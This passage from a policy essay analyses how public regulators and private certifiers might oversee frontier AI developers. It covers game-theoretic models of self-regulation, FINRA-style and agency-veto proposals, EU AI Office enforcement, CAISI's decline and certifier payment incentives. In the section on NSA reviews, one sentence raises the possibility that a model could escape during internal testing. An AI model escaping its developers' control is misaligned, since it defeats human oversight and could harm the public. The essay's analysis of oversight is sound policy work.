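Núñez Errázuriz does not solve the harder case in which the SRO and the regulator both report at fixed intervals, say once a year, and may have found the same violation. In that case, neither more diligence nor the regulator's arrival would necessarily shrink violations. This could be the more realistic case if AI certifiers and regulators publish annual reports.

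### Exposure has to track care

The diligence condition from the base game is easy to extend. Write e for the total yearly chance of exposure, γp + q, with el for a lax SRO and eh for a diligent one. The SRO chooses diligence when

c < (πH − πL) · δ(el − eh) / [1 − δ(1 − el)]

where c is the yearly cost of diligence, πH − πL is the premium and δ is the discount factor. The table keeps γ at 0.2 and the other figures from the worked example.

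| What the regulator does | Yearly chance of exposure if the SRO is lax | Yearly chance of exposure if it is diligent | Limit on c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 6% | 18.9 |
| Finds violations in 30% of lax years and 10% of diligent years | 40% | 16% | 47.0 |
| Finds violations in 20% of years either way | 30% | 26% | 9.7 |
| Exposes the SRO's laxity itself in 20% of lax years | 30% | 6% | 58.4 |

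These illustrative figures keep the SRO's chances of discovery fixed at 50% and 30%, although a real developer would respond to the regulator by committing smaller violations.

A regulator more than doubles the limit if its findings depend on how diligent the SRO has been. It cuts the limit by about half if it finds just as much whether or not the SRO was diligent, because an SRO that expects to be exposed within a few years whatever it does has less future income to protect. A regulator of AI developers could easily make this mistake, for example by publishing every missing signature or every dangerous answer that somebody gets out of a model, since these turn up at careful developers too.

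The formula also shows how well the regulator has to distinguish diligence from laxity. When the SRO becomes diligent, the regulator's findings must fall by a larger percentage than the old limit was of the premium. The old limit here was 18.9% of the premium, so a regulator that finds violations in 20% of lax years has to find them in fewer than about 16.2% of diligent ones. At γ = 0.6 the old limit was 29.2%, and findings would have to fall by more than that. A regulator that distinguishes poorly is therefore more likely to weaken a certifier's incentives when they are already strong.

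The regulator in the table's last row examines the certifier and publishes what it learns about the certifier's diligence. It exposes a lax certifier less often than the inspector in the second row does, but it still does better because it never punishes a diligent one. The regulator would have to recognise a diligent review, which may be difficult.

### When the developer responds

Núñez Errázuriz finds that a public regulator's inspections of developers could make an already diligent self-regulatory organization (SRO) more or less diligent. The SRO has a new reason to prevent violations, since the regulator may find them. When violations are already small, extra diligence also produces fewer awkward findings. But a developer that the regulator has already made careful may respond less to the SRO, so the SRO's effort achieves less.

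For example, suppose that p = x²y, as in the base game, and T = 1. A lax SRO chooses y = 0.5 and a diligent one chooses y = 1. Then add a regulator with q = x². In the table, the developer chooses its best violation in each case.

| | Violation if the SRO is lax | Violation if it is diligent | Limit on c at γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulator | 1 | 0.5 | 23.7 |
| Regulator inspects the developer | 0.33 | 0.25 | 20.2 |

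Doubling its effort lets the SRO halve the violation when there is no regulator, but reduces it by only a quarter when there is one. If diligence costs 22, the SRO is therefore diligent without the regulator and lax with it. The violation still falls from 0.5 to 0.33 when the regulator is added, because the regulator's deterrence outweighs the SRO's reduced effort.

Núñez Errázuriz can construct cases in which adding a public regulator makes the violation larger, but he thinks them unlikely. The SRO would have to relax its oversight so much that the developer felt less constrained than when the SRO was its only overseer.

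He concludes that examining the SRO is enough when it already has some reason to be diligent. In that case, more leaks always increase its diligence, whereas inspecting its members might reduce it. If the SRO is idle, inspecting its members is safer because it reduces violations even if the SRO never does anything. A government that knew little about AI certifiers might therefore start with inspections, although this is the job it is least equipped to do.

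In both cases the SRO is still motivated by the premium that buyers pay, so it has little reason to prevent harm to anyone else, such as the power company. The regulator can threaten the developer directly, but it cannot give the SRO a reason to protect third parties unless it has some other leverage over the SRO.

### A threat the government need not carry out

One way a public regulator can influence a certifier is by threatening to take over its work. In *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight*, DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty (2005) modelled a self-regulatory organisation (SRO) of brokers that sets its own rules on investigations. It chooses to investigate too little but, unlike the SRO in Núñez Errázuriz's game, it doesn't hide anything.

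A customer gives a broker money to invest, and only the broker sees how the investment turns out. *Self-Regulatory Organizations under the Shadow of Governmental Oversight* (Van Koten and Ortmann, 2014) assigns payoffs and probabilities to the model for an experiment. In the main version, the investment has a 25% chance of returning 200 and otherwise returns 20. A broker who receives 200 can report 20 and keep the other 180.

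1. The SRO chooses what share of low reports it will investigate and how heavily it will punish a lie. It wants the brokers to do as well as possible.
2. The government sees this choice and decides how many more reports to investigate itself. It wants the customers to do as well as possible.
3. Customers decide whether to invest. Those who do offer a broker a contract with a fee for reporting success.
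4. The investment succeeds or fails, the broker reports, and the SRO and the government investigate some of the low reports.

The fee has to be large enough to make honesty worthwhile. A lying broker keeps 180 if nobody investigates and nothing if somebody does. If p is the total share of low reports that the SRO and the government investigate, the smallest sufficient fee satisfies

u(fee) = (1 − p) · u(180)

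where u measures how much the broker values money. In the experiment, u is proportional to a square root, which makes the fee 180(1 − p)². Without investigations the fee has to be the full 180. More investigations let customers pay less.

Customers pay for investigations, which cost 10 each when the SRO conducts them and 40 each when the government does. Some customers have better alternatives to investing than others, so more of them invest when the return is higher. The payoffs in the table come from the experiment, and the other columns follow from its assumptions.

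| Who investigates low reports | Fee for a success | Customer's expected return | Customers who invest | Brokers' payoff | Government's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 180 | 20 | 15% | 10 | 1 |
| SRO, 32% | 83 | 42 | 37% | 17 | 7 |
| SRO, 67% | 20 | 55 | 50% | 11 | 13 |
| Government, 67% | 20 | 40 | 35% | 8 | 6 |

Without a public regulator, the self-regulatory organization (SRO) investigates 32% of low reports. It investigates some because brokers earn nothing from customers who stay away. It stops at 32% because with more investigation, brokers would lose more from lower fees than they would gain from extra customers. Customers would be much better off if the SRO investigated 67%.

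The brokers compete for customers under the same lax rules, which keep fees high for all of them. An earlier version, *The Enforcement Policy of a Self-Regulatory Organization* (DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty, 2000), showed that brokers who don't mind risk can do as well this way as a monopoly would. It also found that an SRO may investigate less when investigations become cheaper, and that it investigates more when customers have better alternatives. Neither finding is encouraging for frontier AI, because automated auditing tools might not lead an industry body to audit more, and a hospital has few other developers to turn to.

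The threat of government investigation changes the SRO's best choice. If the SRO investigates nothing, the government investigates 67% of reports, and the brokers' payoff is 8. If the SRO investigates 32%, the government adds another 32%, and the brokers get 10. If the SRO investigates 67%, the government has no reason to investigate more, and the brokers get 11. The SRO therefore chooses 67%, which DeMarzo and colleagues describe as "just enough to pre-empt any government enforcement".

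The government would investigate if the self-regulatory organization (SRO) were lax, but it never has to. Its inspections cost four times as much as the SRO's, which drives customers away, so the brokers would rather have the SRO investigate. The threat to step in is believable because the government gains by carrying it out. When the SRO investigates only 32% of reports, stepping in raises the government's payoff from 7 to 9.

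This may be the best way to protect people who are not customers. The SRO has to satisfy the government, which in the model cares only about customers' interests but in practice could care about other people's too. A government that also worried about the power company would want more checks on weight security, and an SRO that wanted to avoid government regulation would have to provide them, even if no hospital cared.

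### Testing the threat

Van Koten and Ortmann tested the model on 168 participants at the University of Economics in Prague. Half of them played the SRO and half the government, over ten rounds with changing partners. The instructions used neutral labels and did not mention regulators. Each SRO player chose how much to investigate, and the government player saw the choice and responded. In most sessions the options were none, low and high.

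In the last few rounds, 50% to 60% of pairs made the choices the theory predicts, compared with the 11% that random play would produce. The government players had the easier task of picking the best reply to a choice they could see, and over 90% did so in the last two rounds. The SRO players had to predict that reply, and many got it wrong, though they improved with practice.

The experiment supports the logic of pre-emption more than its relevance to any industry. Participants' payoff tables assumed that customers and brokers would behave as in the theory, so the experiment tested whether people could find the best move. In one of the four variants, having only three options also changed the prediction to both players choosing low, so the SRO's best move did not keep the government out.

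### Who moves first

The threat depends on the government seeing how much the self-regulatory organization actually investigates before deciding what to do. In *Self-regulation and Meta-regulation*, van Koten (2018) objects that the government will often see only an announcement. An AI certifier might promise 60 days of testing at every developer, and the regulator might not learn until the following year that the certifier had done only 20.

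If the SRO announces that it will investigate 67% of reports, and the government believes it and stays out, the SRO can quietly investigate only 32% and raise the brokers' payoff from 11 to 17. The government can foresee this, so it ignores the announcement and investigates 67% itself. The SRO then does best by doing nothing. The brokers end up with 8 and the government with 6, instead of the 11 and 13 they could have had.

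Van Koten proves that, under certain conditions, this outcome is general when the government and the SRO choose at the same time how much to investigate. The government always wants the same total amount of investigation, so it makes up whatever the SRO leaves undone. The SRO does less when the government does more. The only equilibrium is therefore one in which the government does all the investigating.

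He finds the same result when the government commits first and the SRO responds. A law requiring an agency to inspect every developer every year might have this effect, since the certifier would know the inspections were coming whatever it did. The proof assumes that customers do better under the government alone than under the SRO alone. The payoffs above narrowly fail to meet this assumption, since customers can expect 40 from the government and 42 from the SRO. A government that had to move first in that game would do better to stay out, for a payoff of 7 instead of 6. If the investment succeeds half the time, the assumption holds easily and the government takes over.

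Van Koten also ran an experiment, with 216 participants in nine sessions at the same university. It used the same main payoffs, but the SRO and government players chose at the same time. The theory predicts that the SRO will not investigate and the government will investigate a lot. Fewer than half the pairs typically made these choices in the first three rounds, but 75% to 85% did in the last few. Hardly any pairs made the choices with the highest combined payoff. He didn't test the version in which the government moves first, so only the version with simultaneous choices has experimental support.

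The SRO becomes useless in this outcome, but brokers still face as many investigations as they would under a diligent SRO. The loss is that each investigation costs four times as much. With frontier AI the loss could be greater, because if the government's inspectors cannot do what the certifier's specialists could have done, nobody makes the more difficult checks.

### What it takes to commit

The SRO can restore the better outcome if it can prove that it will carry out the policy it announced. Van Koten suggests light government oversight, which would only check whether the SRO does so and penalise it if it doesn't. In the example, the brokers gain 6 if the SRO departs from that policy. If the regulator checks in one year out of four, a penalty of more than 24 would make this unprofitable on average.

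Such a regulator would read much the same files as the one in Núñez Errázuriz's game, but it would look for evidence of work instead of hidden violations. Before a review, an AI certifier could tell the regulator how many specialist days it planned and which systems it would examine. Afterwards, it could hand over its records. The regulator would also need to find out who was responsible for any shortfall. SecureBio, for example, got less time than agreed to evaluate Astra, so penalizing SecureBio would have punished the wrong party.

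A penalty might not be necessary, because the regulator and the certifier deal with each other every year. Suppose the government stays out as long as the SRO has kept its promises, and takes over permanently once it learns of a broken one. An SRO that cheats gets 17 this year and 8 a year from then on, while an honest one gets 11 every year. The SRO does better by being honest if its discount factor is above two-thirds, which is not very demanding. But the government still has to find out what the SRO did, even if only a year later.

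The government has to be able to carry out its threat, which depends on the cost of its inspections. In the main three-option game, an investigation costs the government 40. If it cost more than about 62, a government facing an SRO that investigated 32% of reports would do better to leave the SRO alone. The SRO would know this and go back to investigating 32%. An agency without engineers, or without a legal right to see a developer's systems, would probably have costs that high. Some agencies might still have other ways to apply pressure. Volden and Wiseman (2012), in *Governmental Regulation and Self-Regulation*, study a government that sets a quality standard but cannot enforce it effectively. A firm in their model can ignore the standard, but may then have to deal with politicians or interest groups.

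The government must also refrain from inspecting developers when the SRO does its job. In the game it has reason to, since unnecessary inspections would lower its payoff from 13 to 10. A real agency might inspect anyway, because it has a budget to spend and a legislature that may ask how many inspections it has made. It would be more likely to refrain if it published a rule that made its inspections of developers depend on what it had found in the certifier's files.

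American securities regulation combines both kinds of oversight. In *Self-regulation and governmental oversight*, van Koten (2021) points out that the Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the brokers themselves as well as FINRA. He cites critics who think the Commission has become so strict with FINRA that it has made the organisation bureaucratic and inflexible.

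## Proposals for a public regulator, and the case against one

Several American plans for an AI regulator copy FINRA's position under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). An industry body would write and enforce safety rules under a government agency's supervision. Dario Amodei and some members of Congress would rather let a government agency keep dangerous models off the market directly, a power the European Union's regulator already has.

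### An industry body under supervision

Mark Thomas, who studied AI governance at Harvard Law School, has the most detailed plan. In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) argues that a developer that spends longer on safety work releases its models later and loses customers. He blames this pressure for Anthropic's decision to drop its safety guarantee for new releases. If every developer had to obey the same body, none would lose business to a less careful rival. A statute could also exempt safety discussions among the body's members from antitrust law.

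His later blueprint, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026), would require any company that maintains a model trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to join. Only a handful of models on the market meet that threshold. The supervising agency would control the threshold, because existing members could set it to their own advantage. Foreign developers would have to follow the rules but could not vote on them.

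Independent governors would outnumber industry governors on the board by two or three. FINRA has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry. A new independent governor would need majority support from both groups, which Thomas thinks would produce people the industry respects. On a board with ten industry governors, the rule would also let any five of them block a candidate they feared would be too strict.

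Thomas expects the members to write one set of rules and then stop unless pushed. The supervisor could therefore demand a rule on a particular subject by a deadline, and impose its own if the response was inadequate. It could also punish developers directly and sanction the industry body for neglecting its duties. As in DeMarzo and colleagues' model, the threat works only if the government has the means to carry it out.

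The body's own staff would audit developers' work, from choosing training data to monitoring models after release. Even a model that a company used only internally would have to pass safety tests. A levy on companies that sell computing power would pay for all this, and those companies would pass the cost on to their customers. Thomas estimates that a good AI engineer is paid roughly $1 million a year, so a levy of 0.1% would pay for 200 of them if spending on computing came to $200 billion a year.

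Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published a looser plan in July 2026. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, for tests of dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Hassabis, too, wants an independent majority on the board, and would recruit winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Thomas would prefer people with the skills of an activist investor, because their job would be to challenge companies rather than design tests.

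Google had already published a FINRA-style plan, called FARO, in June. Under it, each country would eventually test its own companies' models and accept other countries' approvals. Days after Hassabis's essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering a similar body (reprinted in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop the proposal, under which the body would report to the SEC. Thomas points out that the SEC has great experience supervising SROs but lacks the expertise and security clearances to judge whether a model could help make biological weapons.

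### An agency that can refuse

Amodei models his proposed agency on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft designs before airlines can use them. The agency could block releases from its first day, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*. Sam Altman has instead proposed an American-led international forum that would certify countries as well as companies.

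Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before its first release and again after major changes. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible extension of 30 more, to look for abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, Gottheimer argues that private testers have neither the capacity nor the clearances to replace such a review.

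NSA reviews could protect strangers such as the power company, but mostly from harm by models on sale. The reviews would examine what a model can do, not how well its developer guards the weights, and a model might escape during internal testing, before the NSA saw it.

Senators have considered a power to block unsafe models too. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026) describes a draft bill that would grant this power, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and override state AI laws.

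| Proposal | Who could stop a release | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Thomas's supervised body | The body or its supervisor, with appeals to the courts | A blueprint that needs a new law |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, once its tests become compulsory | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan a standards authority, but without federal oversight |
| Treasury plan | Unsettled | Under White House review in July; the September accord created no such body |
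| Amodei's agency | The agency | A proposal; the Senate draft contains a similar power |
| Gottheimer's review | The NSA, within its deadline | A bill introduced on 10 November and referred to House committees |

### Which tests a government should run itself

A government could also run some tests and leave the rest to private auditors. To find out how to divide the work, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared nine auditing regimes in *Public vs Private Bodies*. Nearly all were American, including those for civil aircraft, cybersecurity at nuclear plants, radio devices and companies' annual reports.

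Public bodies did more of the auditing where the risks were severe and uncertain, the information was sensitive, safety claims were expensive to verify and a few firms dominated the market. Aircraft and nuclear cybersecurity meet these conditions. Radio devices are less dangerous and far too numerous for an agency to test each one, so private parties do most of the testing.

Stein and colleagues derive three steps from these cases. A government should first ask whether an audit is critical enough to need an auditor that the company did not choose. It should then ask who has the staff, skills and access to do the audit, or could acquire them efficiently. Finally, it should use the answers to decide which kind of auditor is suitable.

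The case for a public auditor of AI depends largely on how far the auditor has to look inside the model. A black-box test uses only the model's answers, a white-box test examines its internal workings, and a grey-box test falls in between. Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved in white-box and grey-box tests for critical dangers, such as help with weapons. These tests need rare expertise, and their results could show criminals how to misuse the model. A private market under public oversight could handle standard black-box tests, audits of company practices and most security audits.

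The hospital's certificate covers company practices, so under this scheme it would still come from a private auditor. The argument therefore makes a good case for public testing of dangerous abilities, but the overseer would still have to deal with the certifier's hidden effort. The security of model weights might also deserve more public involvement than the general rule gives it, since most of the people a theft would harm are not customers. Stein and colleagues do make an exception for security audits that involve sensitive information.

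The study also covers only nine cases, and it did not measure how well the regimes worked. It assumes that a regime works when its auditors suit the industry's risks. Agencies might have kept control of nuclear and aviation audits for historical reasons, even if other arrangements would have been safer. The rough estimate that a public body would need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction the size of the United States depends on the same comparison.

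### The regulator Europe already has

The European Commission's AI Office began enforcing the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). It can demand documents and warn of fines for misleading answers (European Commission, *Article 91*). It can also ask a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model (European Commission, *Article 93*).

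The Office can also test models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to request as much access as the developer's own employees have, including access to the weights. The Office may make the developer switch off any logs that would show what the evaluators were doing. METR had to negotiate its access to Anthropic, but the Office can set a time limit and specify the conditions.

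In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if the evidence so far points to a breach. This gives it something like the veto Amodei wants, but a European release goes ahead unless the Commission intervenes, while an aircraft design has to wait for approval.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. The compliance firm Nemko Digital says the Commission asked what access developers give outside evaluators and whether they act on the evaluators' safety recommendations.

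These are useful questions for a regulator working alongside private certifiers. If it routinely asked developers about access, it could learn of a shortened review, such as SecureBio's of Astra, without relying on the evaluator to disclose it. The Office also has a whistleblower tool, and companies that build products on a model can use the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). A supplier of hospital software could report suspicions that no single hospital could prove.

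Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act. Regulators will assume that a company that follows the code also follows the law, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls a strong incentive to sign. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) summary of the code, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators assess their most advanced models and must give those evaluators adequate access. A developer may skip the outside evaluation if it has shown that its model is as safe as one already assessed, or if it cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts.

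The second exemption could matter a lot while there are only a few dozen evaluation organisations in the world. The code also leaves open how independent and qualified an evaluator should be. The AI Office invited experts to a workshop on this in June 2026 (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026), so its officials were still working out the requirements for certifiers less than two months before enforcement began.

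The Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, according to Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That is a substantial team, but well short of the hundreds of auditors Stein and colleagues expect a large jurisdiction to need. After four months of enforcement, it is also too early to judge whether the Office can find lapses that private evaluators miss.

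### Blocking releases without a regulator

The United States has no comparable regulator, but its government restricted two companies' models in the summer of 2026. After Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced the company to disable it. According to Axios, Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating the release of its strongest models, with no established rules to follow. OpenAI hoped to avoid the same treatment and at first offered GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. It released the model to the public in July after testing and negotiations with the Commerce Department.

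President Trump's order of 2 June explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing. Dean Ball, who proposed exchanging certification for protection from lawsuits, argued in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* that the government had created a licensing system anyway. He noted that he was not speaking for OpenAI. His main complaint was that nobody, including the officials who gave permission, knew what a developer had to do to get it. He expected that officials without a standard would answer "no" every time.

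The episode is strong evidence against letting officials block models without a published standard. It is much weaker evidence against an agency with written rules, deadlines and appeals, since the companies had none of these. It also undermines the idea that a country can keep politicians away from AI releases by not creating a regulator, because the government used export controls, which it would still have if every proposal in this section failed.

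Hospitals learned little from the restrictions, because the government acted out of fear of what the models could do, not because it had found the developers careless. When the models came back, buyers could not tell whether the companies had fixed something or simply bargained well.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests advanced models, was poorly equipped to supply a standard. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. Ball cites reports that the rest of the staff spent much of the crisis under a stop-work order and could not talk to other agencies.

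By November the centre had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but still no permanent head. According to the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, it had stopped publishing its research and had a yearly budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Officials had asked its staff to report informally to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials there.

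CAISI's troubles show that an American administration can disable a small testing office in a few months. The British institute has kept a much larger budget and still publishes results, so these troubles do not show that governments are unable to test models. CAISI's silence may be the most damaging part, because an office that publishes nothing cannot expose what a certifier has hidden.

### Objections to any public regulator

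Some objections apply however a government designs its regulator. Officials know less than the developers they examine, and they have more to learn with each new model. Thomas notes that much of the relevant knowledge about training and testing is secret or exists only in insiders' heads. Even if a law makes a company hand over its files, officials need experience to see what is missing from them. Engineers with that experience are expensive, and CAISI's entire budget would pay for only ten of them at $1 million each.

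One reply is that agencies learn from access. Stein and colleagues report that in several industries, including aviation and life sciences, public bodies used years of access to company information to write more standardised guidelines, and could later leave more of the auditing to private firms. An agency short of experts could also start with the certifier's files, provided the certifier has done enough work to make them informative. Neither reply helps with the threat in Thomas's design, because a supervisor would have trouble pressuring an industry body to write a good rule if it could not write one itself.

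Private certifiers lack some of the same knowledge that public regulators lack. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that there is no settled science of assessing frontier models. Standard tests become too easy, nobody reports the uncertainty in the results, and systems change after the assessment. These problems are a reason to trust any certificate less, whether a company or a government issued it.

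Developers could also capture the regulator. They are few, rich and well connected, and officials would depend on them for explanations, access and perhaps their next jobs. Bessent, who had helped develop the Treasury plan, told Congress in September that the large developers must not be allowed to capture their regulators (FedScoop, *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*). Thomas replies that the companies already influence policy through private lobbying, and that public rule-making would at least let outsiders see and answer the companies' arguments.

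That reply is only partly convincing, because a captured regulator can give a developer official approval, which lobbying cannot. The danger is that hospitals would believe the regulator was checking the developer. If they ignored the regulator, its capture would leave them roughly where they were without one.

An honest regulator can also make buyers less careful. A hospital that hears of a government review may stop checking the model itself, even if the review had nothing to do with the hospital's needs. The NSA would check whether a model helps with hacking or weapons, not whether it gives wrong doses. Under Gottheimer's bill, a model could also reach the market because the government had run out of time, and buyers might mistake this for approval.

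Nguyen and colleagues would reduce this danger by having the body state plainly that its early evaluations deserve only provisional confidence. They would also have it certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one model's results on one day. Publishing unclassified ratings would give buyers some information even when the details had to stay secret. These measures would help careful readers, but many hospitals would probably still remember only that a model had passed. Private certificates can mislead hospitals in the same way, though an official one may be more reassuring.

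Politics is a greater danger for a public regulator than for a private certifier. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will. An administration could go easy on a developer it liked or expose trivial faults at one it disliked. If findings depended on politics instead of care, certifiers would also have less reason to be diligent. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a matter of national security, which needs executive discretion and secrecy.

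Thomas has a stronger answer to political interference than those who hope that moving CAISI closer to the president will bring it more money and attention. In his design, the president could not remove the industry body's board, so the body's independence would not depend on the supervising agency. But that agency would still approve the rules and budget and could veto new independent governors, so the design would slow political interference without preventing it. Europe has a similar problem because the AI Office belongs to a Commission that has pushed for independence from foreign technology and now regulates American companies.

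Regulation could also protect the leading companies from competition. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have lawyers, security teams and contacts in government, and Axios reports that start-ups and developers of open models would find certification much harder. The opinion newsletter Amuse on X argues that a firm with $5 billion in revenue can absorb a delay but a lab of 12 engineers cannot.

Thomas answers that training a frontier model already costs billions of dollars in computing, so the cost of compliance would keep few rivals out. This seems right for companies above his threshold. The argument is weaker for firms that only run other people's models, because under his plan a business that wanted to use a foreign open-weight model (one whose weights anybody can download) might have to pay for safety tests itself. He suggests reducing that burden with a public registry of approved models,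 which the government would pay to test.

Finally, a body that could see every developer's unreleased models would be a prime target for spies. Nguyen and colleagues raise this concern about a FINRA-style body, but it applies equally to an agency. European rules require the Commission to check an expert's security before appointing them. Testing models on the developers' own premises would avoid gathering them in one place, though the findings would still attract spies.

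### Objections to an agency veto

An official may lose their career for approving a model that later helps to kill people, but will rarely be blamed for delaying a safe one. An agency with a veto therefore has reason to be too cautious. Ball explains that delays cost developers money because they earn back much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. He also argues that developers improve their safeguards by watching how large numbers of people use a model, which they cannot do before the model is approved.

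Gottheimer's bill limits the delay with a deadline. If every American developer faces the same 60 days, none of them loses ground to another, although foreign rivals might gain. But if the reviewers are short of staff, models they fail to examine by the deadline can go on sale, which might even benefit a developer with an especially complicated model. Congress would have to pay for enough reviewers, and its support for CAISI so far is not encouraging.

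The NSA would also be an odd choice to inform buyers. It has the clearances for dangerous tests, but much of what it found would probably remain classified. Buyers such as hospitals would then never see the results, so a private certifier could gain little credit for preparing a developer well. This objection applies only to Gottheimer's choice of agency, since an agency modelled on the FAA could publish its standards and most of its decisions.

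### Objections to copying FINRA

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that the dangers are real but doubts that Congress can create an AI equivalent of FINRA. American courts let private bodies help regulate an industry only if public officials keep the final say. In *Alpine Securities Corp. v. FINRA*, a federal appeals court concluded early in the case that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the decision. Expulsion would in effect have put the firm out of business.

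An AI body that could block releases would have similar power. If its refusals took effect at once, a developer could sue on the same grounds. If they had to wait for a government review, the body would lose much of the speed that justified a private regulator. Cato predicts that self-regulation would eventually become "federal administration by another name" as the government kept tightening its control, the way it did over brokers.

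Thomas already concedes much of this in his design. The industry body would handle inspections and lighter penalties, while the supervisor would approve every new rule and handle suspensions and large fines. He would limit the supervisor's power to edit rules, require it to give reasons and let the courts settle disputes. These limits might slow the drift that Cato fears. But if a model failed the industry body's tests a week before release, somebody would still have to decide quickly whether it could go ahead.

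Cato would instead split the work among several private bodies, each overseen by an agency with expertise in its subject. A cybersecurity body might answer to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and a biology body to the Department of Health and Human Services. CAISI would set a common minimum standard. Private experts would write and run the tests, but only the government could compel disclosure, suspend a model or bar a developer from the market.

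This division of powers is sensible, and it would probably survive a legal challenge better than a single body that made rules, inspected developers and punished them. Splitting the experts among several bodies is harder to justify because there are so few of them. Cato recognises that developers might look for the most lenient body. A lapse in weight security could also be no single body's responsibility, since thieves might use the same stolen model for hacking or for making a virus. The minimum standard would then have to cover weight security, and CAISI would need far more staff than it has now to write such a standard.

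Nguyen and colleagues would separate the functions by funding source. Only money from outside the industry would pay for defining "safe", while AI companies could pay for shared testing equipment. Institutions with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations, under agreements that tied several years of funding to guaranteed access, so that a developer could not quietly withdraw the money or the access. They also warn that allied governments will hesitate to accept safety standards from an American body funded by the American AI industry.

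## Who picks and pays the certifier

Nguyen and colleagues want contracts that stop a developer from quietly withdrawing an evaluator's funding. At present, a developer could withdraw it openly. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor. The FRONTIER Act would let the largest developers choose among licensed verifiers, and California's verifiers may charge the companies they assess. Critics think a certifier chosen or paid by the company it assesses will examine that company less thoroughly. If they are right, the way certifiers are chosen and paid has to change, and it is not obvious that the industry could change it without a public regulator.

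### What leniency is worth

Suppose a certifier reviews a developer every year and expects $10 million in future profit if the developer rehires it. A thorough review costs the certifier $500,000 more than a nominal one. It also irritates the developer, which rehires the certifier 90% of the time after a nominal review but only 60% of the time after a thorough one. A nominal review therefore saves the certifier $500,000 and raises its expected future profit by $3 million.

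If news of a lax review would cost the certifier $40 million in other work, it has a financial reason to be thorough only when the chance of discovery is above 8.75%. At 8.75%, the expected loss is $3.5 million, which equals the certifier's gain from a lax review.

Rival certifiers matter because a developer irritated by a thorough review can switch to one of them. In the table, only the chance that the developer returns after a thorough review changes.

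| Who else could certify the developer | Chance it returns after a thorough review | Gain from a nominal review | Chance of discovery needed to deter one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, or an outside body assigns the certifier | 90% | $0.5 million | 1.25% |
| One or two easier rivals | 60% | $3.5 million | 8.75% |
| Many easier rivals | 20% | $7.5 million | 18.75% |

Diligence is much easier to enforce when the developer doesn't choose its certifier. Somebody still has to check the certifier's work occasionally, because even a certifier that cannot lose its client saves $500,000 by skimping.

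Shopping around can also undermine certification even when every certifier is honest. Suppose each of five certifiers has a 20% chance of mistakenly passing a careless developer, and their mistakes are independent. A careless developer that can consult all five in private and publish only the best result will get a pass 67% of the time.

### The auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on whether a different payment rule helps comes from a two-year experiment with factories in Gujarat, India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

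Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit. Each plant in the study chose and paid its own private audit firm. As safeguards, the regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000, so auditors were evidently not taking all the readings.

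The experiment covered 473 plants and put about half of them under a new system. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges then made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

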